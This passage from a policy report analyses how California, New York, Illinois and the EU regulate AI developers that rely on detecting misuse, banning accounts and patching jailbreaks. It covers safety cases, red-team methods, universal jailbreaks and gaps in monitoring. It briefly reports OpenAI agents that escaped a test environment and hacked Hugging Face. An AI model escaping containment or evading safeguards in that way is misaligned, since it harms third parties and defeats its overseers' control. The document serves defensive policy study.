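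The definition of "deploy" determines how much a developer can learn before it has to publish its report. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. A company can therefore invite testers to attack its monitoring system and use their findings in the report. A pilot with a dozen paying customers would count, even if the company planned to study how they used the model. In California, a company can use what it learns from staged access to decide whether to admit more users later, but it cannot delay the report until it has seen how ordinary customers use the model.

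Patching a model may turn it into a substantially modified version that needs a new report. The statute lets the developer decide which updates qualify, but its framework must explain how it decides. Retraining a model to refuse one newly discovered trick would rarely count as a substantial modification, and a company could write its criteria so that hardly any update would count.

### The rule against misleading statements

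SB 53 prohibits any frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The rule can apply to a blog post, an interview or a sales presentation, as well as to the documents that the statute requires.

The rule is particularly important for reactive safeguards because outsiders can rarely see them working. Anyone can test whether a chatbot refuses a question about anthrax, but only the company knows how many flagged accounts its staff reviewed last week. A company's claim that it monitors all use of its model for signs of weapons development is probably misleading if it has agreed to keep no logs for some business customers. A statement that it "promptly" bans dangerous users is probably misleading too if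 flagged accounts wait three months for review.

An exception covers statements that a developer made in good faith and that were also reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believes that the company catches nearly all misuse would still need some basis for saying so, such as test results. If the tests later prove to have been too easy, the exception would probably protect the original statement, but not a repetition of it after the company knew about the problem.

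Together, these duties let a large developer release a model in California while relying mainly on detection and patching, even against catastrophic misuse, as long as it describes this approach truthfully and follows it. If a user evades these safeguards and causes a disaster, the disaster alone would not put the developer in breach of SB 53. The developer would have to report the incident, and the Attorney General could penalise it for any promise it had broken.

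SB 53 states that its duties add to those under other laws, so victims could still sue for negligence, and a published framework might help them show what the company knew about the danger. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by the company's AI agents. In SB 53's findings, the legislature also wrote that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but this is a statement of what legislators believed and carries no penalty.

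### New York's new office and Illinois's auditors

New York's amended act has much the same rules as California's on frameworks, transparency and misstatements. Its main addition is a specialised office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office collects the disclosure statements that large developers must file, can make rules to carry out the act, and charges developers for its costs. California has no comparable body, although its Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of risks from internal use.

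The New York office could make disclosure more useful. Officials who read every framework would notice that one company promises to investigate flagged accounts within a day while another gives no deadline. They would find it much harder to use their rule-making power to require a particular standard of safety, because the legislature removed that requirement from the act.

In Illinois, audits will start in 2028 for most large developers and will test mainly whether the developer has substantially complied with its own framework. If a company has promised to review flagged accounts within 48 hours, an auditor might sample 200 cases, check the review times against that limit, and check whether staff banned the users they said they would. All 200 cases could pass even if the classifier that flags accounts misses most of the people planning an attack, because the sample includes only flagged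 accounts.

The audit therefore mainly checks whether a developer has done what it promised, but it could extend to results in two ways. The auditor's assessment of internal controls might expose a company that never measures what its classifier misses. A developer could also commit in its framework to catching a stated share of simulated attacks, which would give the auditor a result to check. That commitment would also give the Attorney General a number to enforce, so few companies are likely to volunteer one unless customers or regulators press them to.

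An audit of whether a developer kept its promises is still quite useful for reactive safeguards, because account enforcement depends on people doing repetitive work under pressure and can get worse without anyone outside noticing. An annual auditor would probably notice if a team had shrunk by half or a review had stopped. California's abandoned audit requirement would have applied the same test of substantial compliance and required the auditor to send the Attorney General a summary within 30 days of finishing.

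### California's laws on outside verification

California returned to outside checks on AI in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two laws. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that can assess AI models and systems for safety and risk. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Both descriptions come from the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

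AB 1405 covers auditors who check compliance with state law, as the Illinois auditors will, while SB 813 covers verification organisations that can assess the risk itself. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes these organisations as having enough technical expertise to review models for safety risks and recommend ways to address those risks. A verifier could tell a developer that its bans come too late to stop a weapons project, even if the developer had banned every account as promised.

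Neither law appears to make developers use these services before release. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that, in the same order, Newsom directed state agencies to recommend changes that would require independent verification of the frameworks. That request suggests SB 813 did not already require it.

Verification may not protect developers from liability. An early version of SB 813 would have helped certified developers defend themselves against some injury claims, but Newsom describes verification under the final law as a source of assessments and recommendations. SB 53 contains no exemption for companies that pass an outside review. To rely on verification for legal protection, a developer would need a specific provision in the enacted text of SB 813.

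Verification could still help a developer indirectly. A favourable report from a competent outsider would be good evidence that a public claim about detection was reasonable, which is one of the two requirements of the good-faith exception. But once a verifier has told a company that its monitoring misses coordinated accounts, the company can no longer claim in good faith that its monitoring is comprehensive.

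Auditors also have commercial reasons to avoid offending the companies they check. Rif Saurous, who works at the AI testing organisation METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The experts who advised Newsom recommended that the state license verification organisations, revoke the licences of those that lose their independence, and consider choosing companies' auditors itself.

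### Disclosure or a substantive duty

Supporters of disclosure argue that the science is too immature for a legal limit on risk. There is no agreed way to calculate the chance that a model will help someone kill 50 people, or how much an account ban reduces that chance. A detection standard written into law in 2025 might have been far too low by 2026. A disclosure law lets companies change their safeguards as attackers change their methods. Newsom similarly argued, when he vetoed SB 1047, that regulation has to keep pace with the technology.

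They also argue that public commitments are more valuable than private ones. Before SB 53, the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and could abandon them without breaking any law. The California report compared AI developers to tobacco companies, which hid their own research on smoking and cancer. Disclosure makes such concealment riskier and gives lawmakers evidence for stricter rules later. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Wiener was still recommending SB 53 as a good national standard in February 2026, though he expected audits to return under California's next governor.

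Critics reply that a company can comply fully with a disclosure law and still be dangerous. When Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025, he linked it to the working group's principle of "trust, but verify" (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Two months later, legislators had cut the audits, reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The Assembly committee likewise says the amendments were meant to address opponents' concerns.

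The dispute intensified after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. State officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Wiener then called Newsom's decision to veto SB 1047 and sign the narrower SB 53 a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

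The attack is stronger evidence for wider incident reporting than for a ban on risky releases, because it happened during testing and no malicious user was behind the agents. SB 1047's requirements for safety protocols and a shutdown capability might have mattered, but its release ban would not obviously have applied. The case also provides little evidence about whether account bans work. Newsom's September order also cited several apparent attempts by individuals to build biological weapons with AI products. Those cases are closer to the misuse that reactive safeguards address, although they may have come to light because detection caught them.

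Newsom has moved towards a substantive duty. In November, his administration recommended that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards for AI developers. It also proposed mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment, and a power for officials to order an emergency shutdown. Bauer-Kahan had made the same argument when her auditor bill became law, saying "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," as quoted in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

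The main weakness of disclosure, as critics rightly say, is that a law that enforces only what companies promise cannot deal with a company that promises too little. SB 53 also makes modest promises safer for the company. The case for disclosure is strongest where failures are small enough to learn from, and few failures involving biological weapons would be. But a ban on "unreasonable risk" would not have specified how good a developer's detection needed to be either. Regulators or courts would have had to decide that, probably after something had gone wrong.

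State baseline standards could fill that gap if they specified tests, such as how many simulated attackers a monitoring system must catch and how early. For now, the standards are only recommendations. California's legislators can introduce new bills when they return on 7 December 2026, and Xavier Becerra succeeds Newsom as governor in January.

### Federal pre-emption

Federal law could override all three statutes, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that discouraged states from regulating AI and called for a uniform national policy, but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute. Wiener called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell states to do nothing either.

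In September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies met Trump and endorsed a federal approach based on self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). Their endorsement did not displace the state laws, and in mid-November Newsom was still describing California as filling a federal vacuum. If Congress pre-empted the state laws without replacing them, large developers could again drop their published commitments on monitoring and bans without a state penalty. Those that supply their models in the EU would still have to justify release there.

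## Evidence that detection and patching will hold

Detection and patching are harder to test before launch than refusals, because they depend on what attackers do after release and how quickly the developer's staff respond. A developer that relies on them still needs evidence to support its Model Report under the EU Code and its public statements under the American state laws.

The evidence can be organised as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes an inability case, in which the developer argues that the model lacks the skill to cause the harm, from a control case, in which the developer argues that its safeguards contain a model that has the skill. Detection and patching are safeguards, so they can support only a control case.

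### The UK institute's five steps

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a public guide from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends five steps for assembling this evidence. The institute is a government body that tests advanced models.

The developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and on what assumptions. The institute suggests turning a rule against using the model for cyberattacks into a requirement that safeguards prevent such use. A developer that relies on detection would need to include a deadline, because otherwise a ban that came a year late would meet the requirement. For example, the requirement could be that staff ban anyone building malware before that person has a working copy.

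Next, the developer lists its planned safeguards, which the institute sorts into three types. System safeguards, such as live filters, stop people who can use the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards keep attackers off the system, and an account ban is mostly a safeguard of this type. Maintenance safeguards, such as patching, keep the others effective over time.

The third step is to gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. Developers can use red-teaming (paying people to attack the system), tests on existing sets of prompts, and automated attacks. The institute wants outsiders to produce some of this evidence or to review the developer's. The fourth step is to plan regular reassessment. Finally, the developer combines the evidence and the plan into a justification that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to. The institute would like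 developers to show this justification to outside reviewers and perhaps publish a redacted version.

A case built on detection and patching is most likely to be weak in its reassessment plan. Test results from launch week are poor evidence of how well the safeguards will work in the sixth month, so an assessor should ask when the next test is due, what result would make the company act, and who has the authority to restrict the model. The steps don't include a pass mark, so the developer sets its own, as it does under the EU Code.

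### Turning red-team effort into an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through these steps for an imaginary developer. All its numbers are hypothetical. Several of the researchers work at the AI Security Institute, whose *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the example as one possible path.

The hypothetical developer wants to show that its assistant, with safeguards on, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, such as a number of deaths a year. It is worried about people with little experience in the field and less than $30,000. Its safeguards include refusal training, live classifiers, identity checks, account bans, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and retraining every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks.

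Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm. Red-teamers then try to get the assistant to answer them. The developer records how many hours each red-teamer spends and how many requests the assistant fulfils, and grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is as helpful as the unprotected model would be. This gives a curve for each red-teamer showing how much effort it takes to get a given amount of help.

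The developer tests bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, testers keep their accounts, but the developer adds hours to their total each time it would have banned them. A second red team determines how many hours to add by trying to get around the identity checks and open new accounts. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that testers cannot use.

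A tester who finds a universal jailbreak (a method that works on almost any request) could finish the whole set of questions in one sitting, before the daily retraining patches it. A real novice could use only a few answers a day, because they have to do laboratory or other work between questions. The developer therefore also retrains whenever a tester has obtained as many answers as a real attacker could use in a day. If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can give variations of each one to different testers to test patching more times.

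The results go into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. Let *a* be the number of attempts a year, *D* the expected damage from a successful one, *f(t)* the distribution of the time attackers are willing to spend, and *p(t)* the chance of success after time *t*. The expected harm per year is then:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the harm the assistant adds.

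Safeguards lower the second figure by slowing attackers down. If a novice needs *r* answers and can use *Q* of them a day, he reaches a given chance of success in r/Q days with an unprotected assistant. If evading the safeguards for those answers takes E(r) days, he needs r/Q + E(r) days to reach the same chance. For example, 60 answers at five a day take 12 days. If jailbreaks and replacement accounts add 50 days, he needs 62, and many novices would give up before then.

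This calculation measures the benefit of a ban only by the time the attacker loses. It leaves out arrests that follow the company's reports to the police, so it somewhat understates the value of detection.

After release, the imaginary developer keeps the red team working and lets it search the internet and buy jailbreaks, as real attackers would. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer commits to strengthening its safeguards or restricting access within a month. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month deadline arbitrary but test it by simulating the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard. With their example settings, risk takes three months to cross the limit because novices need time to finish an attempt, so a month is fast enough. A month would be too slow if the jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days,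 and they leave such fast threats as an open question.

The simulation optimistically assumes that a newly released jailbreak does not attract more attackers. A bigger gap is that Clymer and colleagues support the claim that the developer will respond within a month only by citing its policy of doing so. They suggest that developers practise their response before release. Records of those drills, including the ones that went badly, would be much better evidence than the policy.

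They also describe the uplift model as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", so an assessor shouldn't put much weight on the final number. The calculation is more useful for finding which assumptions the case depends on. For instance, if the risk stays low only when attackers need at least two months, the assessor knows to check the evidence for that figure first.

### How well patches work in tests

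*Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) built a benchmark to test whether a developer could block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. In one defence, a language model writes many variations on each jailbreak the developer has seen, and the developer trains a guard model to block them. This substantially reduced the success of both similar and unfamiliar attacks, with a modest rise in refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic helped to fund one of the researchers and later adopted the method. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports a smaller gain against unfamiliar attacks.

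This result came from a laboratory test that started after the developer already had an example. In deployment, the company first has to find one. Peng and colleagues listed real-time detection among the problems that needed more research.

The following year, Anthropic tried the method on attacks by human red-teamers and published the results in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). It split about 16,000 prompts by date, trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The share of successful attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, although Anthropic warned that deploying it could take days. On some sets of advanced biology questions, the share of harmless requests blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

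Splitting the prompts by date makes the test more realistic, because a company always trains on past attacks and faces future ones. But the people who wrote the later prompts were not attacking the patched classifier. The 0.53% result is therefore good evidence that a patch can stop variations on a known attack, but weak evidence of how long the patch would last once attackers started working around it. An assessor should ask for a second round in which skilled testers attack the patched system.

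Patches can also stop working when the developer retrains the model or replaces a filter. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of preparing the GPT-6 Astra model for release, describes a check for this. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to make sure the new safeguards still cover them, but it does not report how many worked again. Anthropic published a similar comparison, with figures, in 2025. On a set of attacks from its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting jailbreaks, an earlier system blocked 93.1% and the version Anthropic was preparing to release blocked 98.3%.

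Some weaknesses have no quick fix. Anthropic expected to make ordinary classifier changes in one to ten days, but allowed weeks or months for attacks that needed a new kind of defence. In 2026, after returning its Claude Fable 5 model to service, Anthropic proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Anthropic may raise the rating if no near-term fix exists. The draft has no repair deadlines, but a developer could set one for each level and let an assessor check how often it met them.

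### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured and what they promised

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. Its policy required it to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough to keep the system from meaningfully increasing anyone's ability to cause catastrophic harm. Under this test, how quickly Anthropic must fix a jailbreak depends on what an attacker could do before the fix.

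Most of Anthropic's firm numbers, however, were about prevention. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier version of its live classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight, taking an estimated 50 hours on average. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, only one of the four winning teams used a universal jailbreak, another had a borderline one, and the other two combined several jailbreaks. Anthropic cautioned that the classifiers it deployed were smaller and might be less robust.

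The 2025 report contained less evidence on detection. Anthropic's offline monitoring, which reviews conversations afterwards, can use more computing power than a live filter. The company planned to run this monitoring on bug-bounty traffic to see how many successful attacks it caught, but the report gave no results. Such a test would provide very useful evidence, because testers report their successes and the company can compare them with its own alerts. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* still lists testing the company's monitoring among the aims.

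Anthropic also estimated that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less, which is at most 73 days a year. This was an expectation, not a measurement. How much protection it implies depends on how long an attacker needs help. Someone who needs months of help would keep losing access, but someone who needs only an afternoon could wait for a day when a jailbreak was available. Anthropic acknowledged that its protection was weaker against threats that require little guidance.

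Anthropic said it would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days if it learned of a change that seriously weakened its argument. It listed possible measures, such as heavier classifiers and larger bounties, but described them as examples, not commitments. Its stated speeds also vary by stage. Building a classifier took under an hour, many fixes would take one to ten days, and *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* gives a target of "days to weeks" for strengthening the classifiers. Only the last two figures help an assessor estimate how long the public might be exposed.

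AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* says OpenAI and especially Anthropic had decent evidence that their biological safeguards were robust, but does not call it a full safety case. That assessment seems fair, particularly for the parts of the companies' argument that depend on a quick response.

OpenAI's September 2026 account of Astra has a similar imbalance. Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at the highest level of cyber risk in its own framework. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement in prevention, but about one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, and OpenAI does not say how many of those its classifiers or investigators would catch.

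*Path to Astra* describes OpenAI's reactive safeguards but does not measure them. They include offline detection, action against the people responsible, and a round-the-clock rapid-response programme. OpenAI also makes the model refuse more kinds of request from accounts it considers high-risk, and its safety overview says it trained Astra to do this. Detection can therefore strengthen prevention even when the evidence against a user is too weak for a ban. However, this helps only with accounts that OpenAI has flagged, and *Path to Astra* does not report what share of dangerous accounts it flags.

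An assessor who receives an account like either of these could ask for the records behind it:

- results from planted accounts run by outsiders, showing how many the company caught and how much help each obtained first;
- the times of the first harmful answer, the first alert, the human review, the ban and the working patch, with the slowest cases as well as the average;
- tests of each important patch by people who know what it changed;
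- the share of traffic that monitoring covers, including traffic from business customers;
- reports from the latest response drills.

### An example with invented figures

The figures in this example are invented. A company wants to release a model that can break into badly protected servers. It estimates that a user who gets past the safeguards could break into two servers a day, and it plans for 100 such users starting on the same day with the same jailbreak.

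In tests with planted accounts, the company detected 80% of the accounts and banned each one within 48 hours of the first harmful answer. Its engineers had a working patch seven days after the first use of the jailbreak. On these figures, the 80 detected users each break into four servers before the ban and the 20 undetected users each break into 14 before the patch, for a total of 80 × 4 + 20 × 14 = 600 servers.

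The undetected users account for nearly half of that. Even instant bans would leave 280 servers compromised, so the company would also have to detect more users or patch faster to get below that number.

Suppose the company has decided, and justified to the assessor, that it will accept at most 800 compromised servers from such a wave. It can then set a limit for each assumption:

| Assumption | Figure at release | Limit | Evidence to keep collecting |
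|---|---|---|---|
| Share of planted accounts detected | 80% | At least 75% | Monthly tests by outsiders |
| Longest time from first harmful answer to ban | 48 hours | 60 hours | Account records |
| Time from first use of the jailbreak to working patch | 7 days | 8 days | Patch records and retests |
| Servers one user can break into per day | 2 | 2 | Capability tests and reports from victims |
| Banned users who return once under a new name | 0 | 5 | Tests of identity checks |

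If all five figures reached their limits together, the total would be exactly 800 servers: 375 from the 75 detected users, 400 from the 25 undetected users, and 25 from the five who returned and were each banned again within 60 hours.

If any figure passes its limit, the justification for release no longer holds as written, even if nobody has yet reported a break-in. A signatory of the EU Code could list these limits in its Model Report among the conditions that would invalidate its justification.

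### Undetected misuse and single successes

The 80% in the example is a share of planted accounts. No company knows what share of real attackers it catches, because it can't count the ones it misses. If its investigators find half as much misuse this year as last year, the company can't tell from its own alerts whether attackers have left or learned to avoid detection.

A developer can partly check its detection rate against cases that outsiders report. When the police, a victim or another company identifies an abusive account, the developer can look up whether its monitoring had already flagged the account. If it had flagged only three out of ten such accounts, a detection rate of 80% in tests probably overstates how much real misuse the monitoring catches. The check is only partial because outsiders are more likely to notice some kinds of misuse than others. For example, a ransomware victim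 knows about the attack, but nobody outside may know about a failed attempt to grow a pathogen.

Anthropic judged that an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak and keeps it secret is unlikely to succeed, as is one who seeks dangerous help through harmless-looking questions. It expected bounty hunters or people who post jailbreaks online to find the same jailbreak before the first attacker could use it for long. This argument is reasonable, but detection records cannot confirm it, because an attacker who succeeded with a secret jailbreak might leave no alert to count.

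A good detection rate also offers little reassurance where one successful attempt is enough to cause a disaster, as with biological weapons. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of safety case is difficult to make where an attacker needs only a few answers. A record without disasters is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company with a 5% chance each year of enabling such an attack would still have about an 86% chance of going three years without one.

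For harms of this kind, an assessor can ask the developer to recalculate the risk as if its staff would ban nobody and patch nothing until the harm is complete. If the recalculated risk is above the level the developer has said it will accept, the developer needs more preventive safeguards to justify release.

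## Monitoring a model once it is on the market

A developer decides whether to release a model based on what it expects attackers to do and how well it expects its safeguards to work. Monitoring after release lets it check those expectations. The EU Code requires signatories to monitor a model from the day they place it on the market until they retire it. The AI Act separately requires monitoring of high-risk AI systems. The American state laws contain very little about monitoring how people use a model.

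### What signatories have to find out

Under Measure 3.5 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute), monitoring should help signatories judge whether a systemic risk might no longer be acceptable and whether their Model Reports need updating. Signatories must also use their best efforts to gather information for predicting when they will have a model in a higher risk tier, though this requirement concerns planning more than misuse.

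The signatory must gather information about what the model can do, how it tends to behave, what its tools and settings make possible, or what effects it has. Those effects include harm from misuse, although the measure does not mention misuse. A company that runs its own chatbot or other product on the model must also monitor the model in that product.

If monitoring reveals a problem, the company may have to assess the model more thoroughly, possibly by repeating the full risk assessment. Under Measure 7.6, it must also update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for release "has been materially undermined". It would have such grounds if, for example, people's use of the model changed materially or a condition listed in the report occurred.

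For its most capable models, a signatory must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this routine update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed. If only attackers' methods have changed, the AI Office may therefore not hear about it unless monitoring gives the company grounds for an update.

The company must finish an update within a reasonable time after it becomes aware of those grounds, so a company that monitors badly may find no reason to update. The Code guards against this mainly by requiring monitoring to be "appropriate", which its glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. If a case for release depends on banning abusers within 60 hours, monitoring that cannot measure how long bans take would hardly be appropriate.

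### Which methods reveal misuse

Measure 3.5 lists eleven methods as examples. Signatories must take them into account but do not have to use them all, and a company would learn little about misuse from several of them.

| Method | Would it reveal misuse? |
|---|---|
| Feedback from end users | Rarely, since people who misuse a model have no reason to report it |
| Reporting channels, including anonymous ones | Yes, if a witness or victim knows about it |
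| Incident report forms | Yes, but often after the harm |
| Bug bounties | Not directly; they reveal weaknesses that someone could exploit |
| Community evaluations and public leaderboards | No; they mostly measure what the model can do |
| Frequent dialogue with affected groups | Sometimes, for harms that many people notice |
| Watching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media | Yes, where people share their methods or leave traces |
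| Support for outside research | Sometimes, if the researchers study real use |
| Privacy-preserving logging and analysis of inputs and outputs | Yes, most directly |
| Records of broken use restrictions and the incidents that followed | Yes, but only breaches that someone has already found |
| Monitoring what outsiders cannot see, such as hidden reasoning | Sometimes, if the model's reasoning shows what a user is trying to do |

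Only log analysis is likely to find a careful user who works alone and tells nobody. It also makes the other methods more useful. For example, a company that finds a new jailbreak on a public forum can search its logs for accounts that used it and check what those users obtained. Without logs, the company could patch the jailbreak but might never learn whether anyone had used it.

The Code's entry on logging also mentions watermarks, which are hidden marks in a model's output. They can help when someone discovers harm elsewhere, such as when police find fake videos and want to know which model produced them.

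Records of broken use restrictions come largely from account enforcement, so they omit breaches that nobody has noticed. They can still show that enforcement is failing. For example, if 300 of the 1,000 accounts a company bans in a month belong to people it had banned before, its bans delay misuse for less time than it may have assumed when it released the model.

The measure does not specify what share of traffic a company must review, how long it must keep logs or how much misuse it must catch. One signatory could scan every conversation while another relied mostly on outside tips, and each could argue that its programme suited its model. The AI Office can ask them to explain, because Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of the processes and key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation.

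### Access for outside evaluators

Under Measure 3.5, signatories must also give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable versions of the model on the market. This includes access to the chain of thought (the reasoning some models write out before they answer), if available. Evaluators must also get the corresponding versions with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a "helpful-only" version without the usual refusal training.

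Evaluators can compare the unprotected model with the public version to see how much the safeguards achieve. If the unprotected model can plan an attack on a server and the public version produces the same plan after an hour of rewording the request, the case for release depends heavily on detecting misuse. But the measure doesn't give evaluators access to real users' conversations, so they can test how someone could misuse the model but can't measure how many people do.

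A company can give evaluators access through an API, on its own premises, on hardware it supplies or by publishing the model's weights. The company chooses the evaluators but must publish suitable selection criteria. It may set different criteria and security measures for access to the unprotected version. The Code does not specify how many evaluators are enough.

An evaluator attacking a model can look much like a person misusing it, and a company embarrassed by the results might close the account or threaten to sue. Measure 3.5 prohibits legal or technical retaliation against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. Banning their accounts would presumably count. To keep this protection, evaluators must not:

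- deliberately disrupt the service without permission;
- deliberately access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law;
- deliberately use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety;
- use their findings to threaten anyone.

They must also follow the company's published procedure for disclosing weaknesses. That procedure cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after the company learns of the findings, except in rare cases such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk. This is ample time for the ordinary classifier changes that Anthropic expected to make in one to ten days, but it may be too short for a weakness that needs a new kind of defence.

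The Code also says that a company can use the evaluators' results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and must not train its models on the test inputs or outputs without the evaluators' express permission. This affects patching, because a company may want to retrain its model on a jailbreak that an evaluator found. Training a separate filter on the jailbreak is probably allowed, since the glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and a small classifier is not one. A company could avoid the question by asking for permission in the access agreement.

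A company does not have to give evaluators this access if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable reference model, usually one the company has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise. The exemption applies separately to each risk, so a company might have to give access for testing cyber risks but not biological ones. The rest of Measure 3.5 still applies.

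The exemption also depends on the reference model remaining safe. If attackers find a way around its safeguards and its risks may no longer be acceptable, it can lose its status as a reference. The company then has six months to find another reference model or carry out the duties it had skipped for the exempted model. Six months is a long time to go without outside testing if both models have the same weakness.

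### Article 72 and the missing template

The EU AI Act's *Article 72* sets a more formal duty, but for high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models. Their providers must collect, document and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to its risks. The data can come from the organisations that use the system (deployers) or from other sources. Sensitive operational data from police forces and other law-enforcement deployers is exempt.

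The provider uses this data to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management under Article 9. Suppose job applicants discover that hidden instructions in a CV make a recruitment tool rank them first. The tool's provider should notice the pattern and reassess the risks. Under the Act's definition, the purpose of a monitoring system is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

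Article 72 also requires a written monitoring plan as part of the system's technical documentation. A provider that already has a plan under certain EU product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices, can add the AI elements to it if the result gives equivalent protection. Measure 3.5 of the Code requires no separate plan, but the signatory's framework must describe its monitoring in general terms.

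The Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for these plans by 2 February 2026. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement in November 2025 and, in an explanatory memorandum, described the change as offering more flexibility. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a template and instead required it to publish guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. Providers must still have a plan, but according to recital 41, the new template is voluntary and they will be able to tailor monitoring to their organisation.

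The guidance is due three months before 2 December 2027, when the postponed rules start to apply to the first group of high-risk systems. Article 72 is in a different chapter from those rules, and Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, treats it as having applied to AI in certain regulated products since 2 August 2026. This makes little practical difference for now, because the Omnibus postponed both the requirements that providers would monitor their systems against and the main rules that classify a system as high-risk.

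Supplying a general-purpose model does not by itself bring a company under Article 72. A software firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model has to monitor the tool, but Article 72 does not require it to pass the data to the model's developer. A developer that sells its own recruitment tool would have to follow Article 72 for the tool and, if it has signed the Code, Measure 3.5 for the model. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office would supervise both the tool and the model.

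### How little the state laws require

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four duties for developers, none of which is a general duty to monitor a model's users.

The closest requirement is that a large developer's framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* also includes this requirement. Since most of these incidents involve death or injury, a developer could probably comply by explaining how it follows news reports and handles calls from the police, and might not have to examine its logs. Under the New York law, the framework must also cover the use of third parties to assess whether mitigations work, but this does not give outside testers a right of access like the one in the Code.

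Both states require large developers to send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. In New York, these will be due every three months or on another reasonable schedule agreed with the state's new office, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. Internal use means use by the company itself, for example to write its own software. A summary could therefore cover a model that ignored its instructions while writing that software, but omit a customer who kept asking about nerve agents over the same period.

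Reports from the public can partly make up for a developer's failure to look for incidents. California's statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel through which developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents. A victim or researcher can use it to report an incident that the developer missed. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

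### What a provider cannot see

Even a careful provider will miss some misuse of its model. Some business customers, such as those handling medical records or trade secrets, may insist that the provider keep none of their data. The provider can still filter their requests live, but it cannot review the conversations later or search them for a newly discovered jailbreak. It may be able to keep metadata, such as the number of blocked requests, and the Code lists metadata analysis among its monitoring methods.

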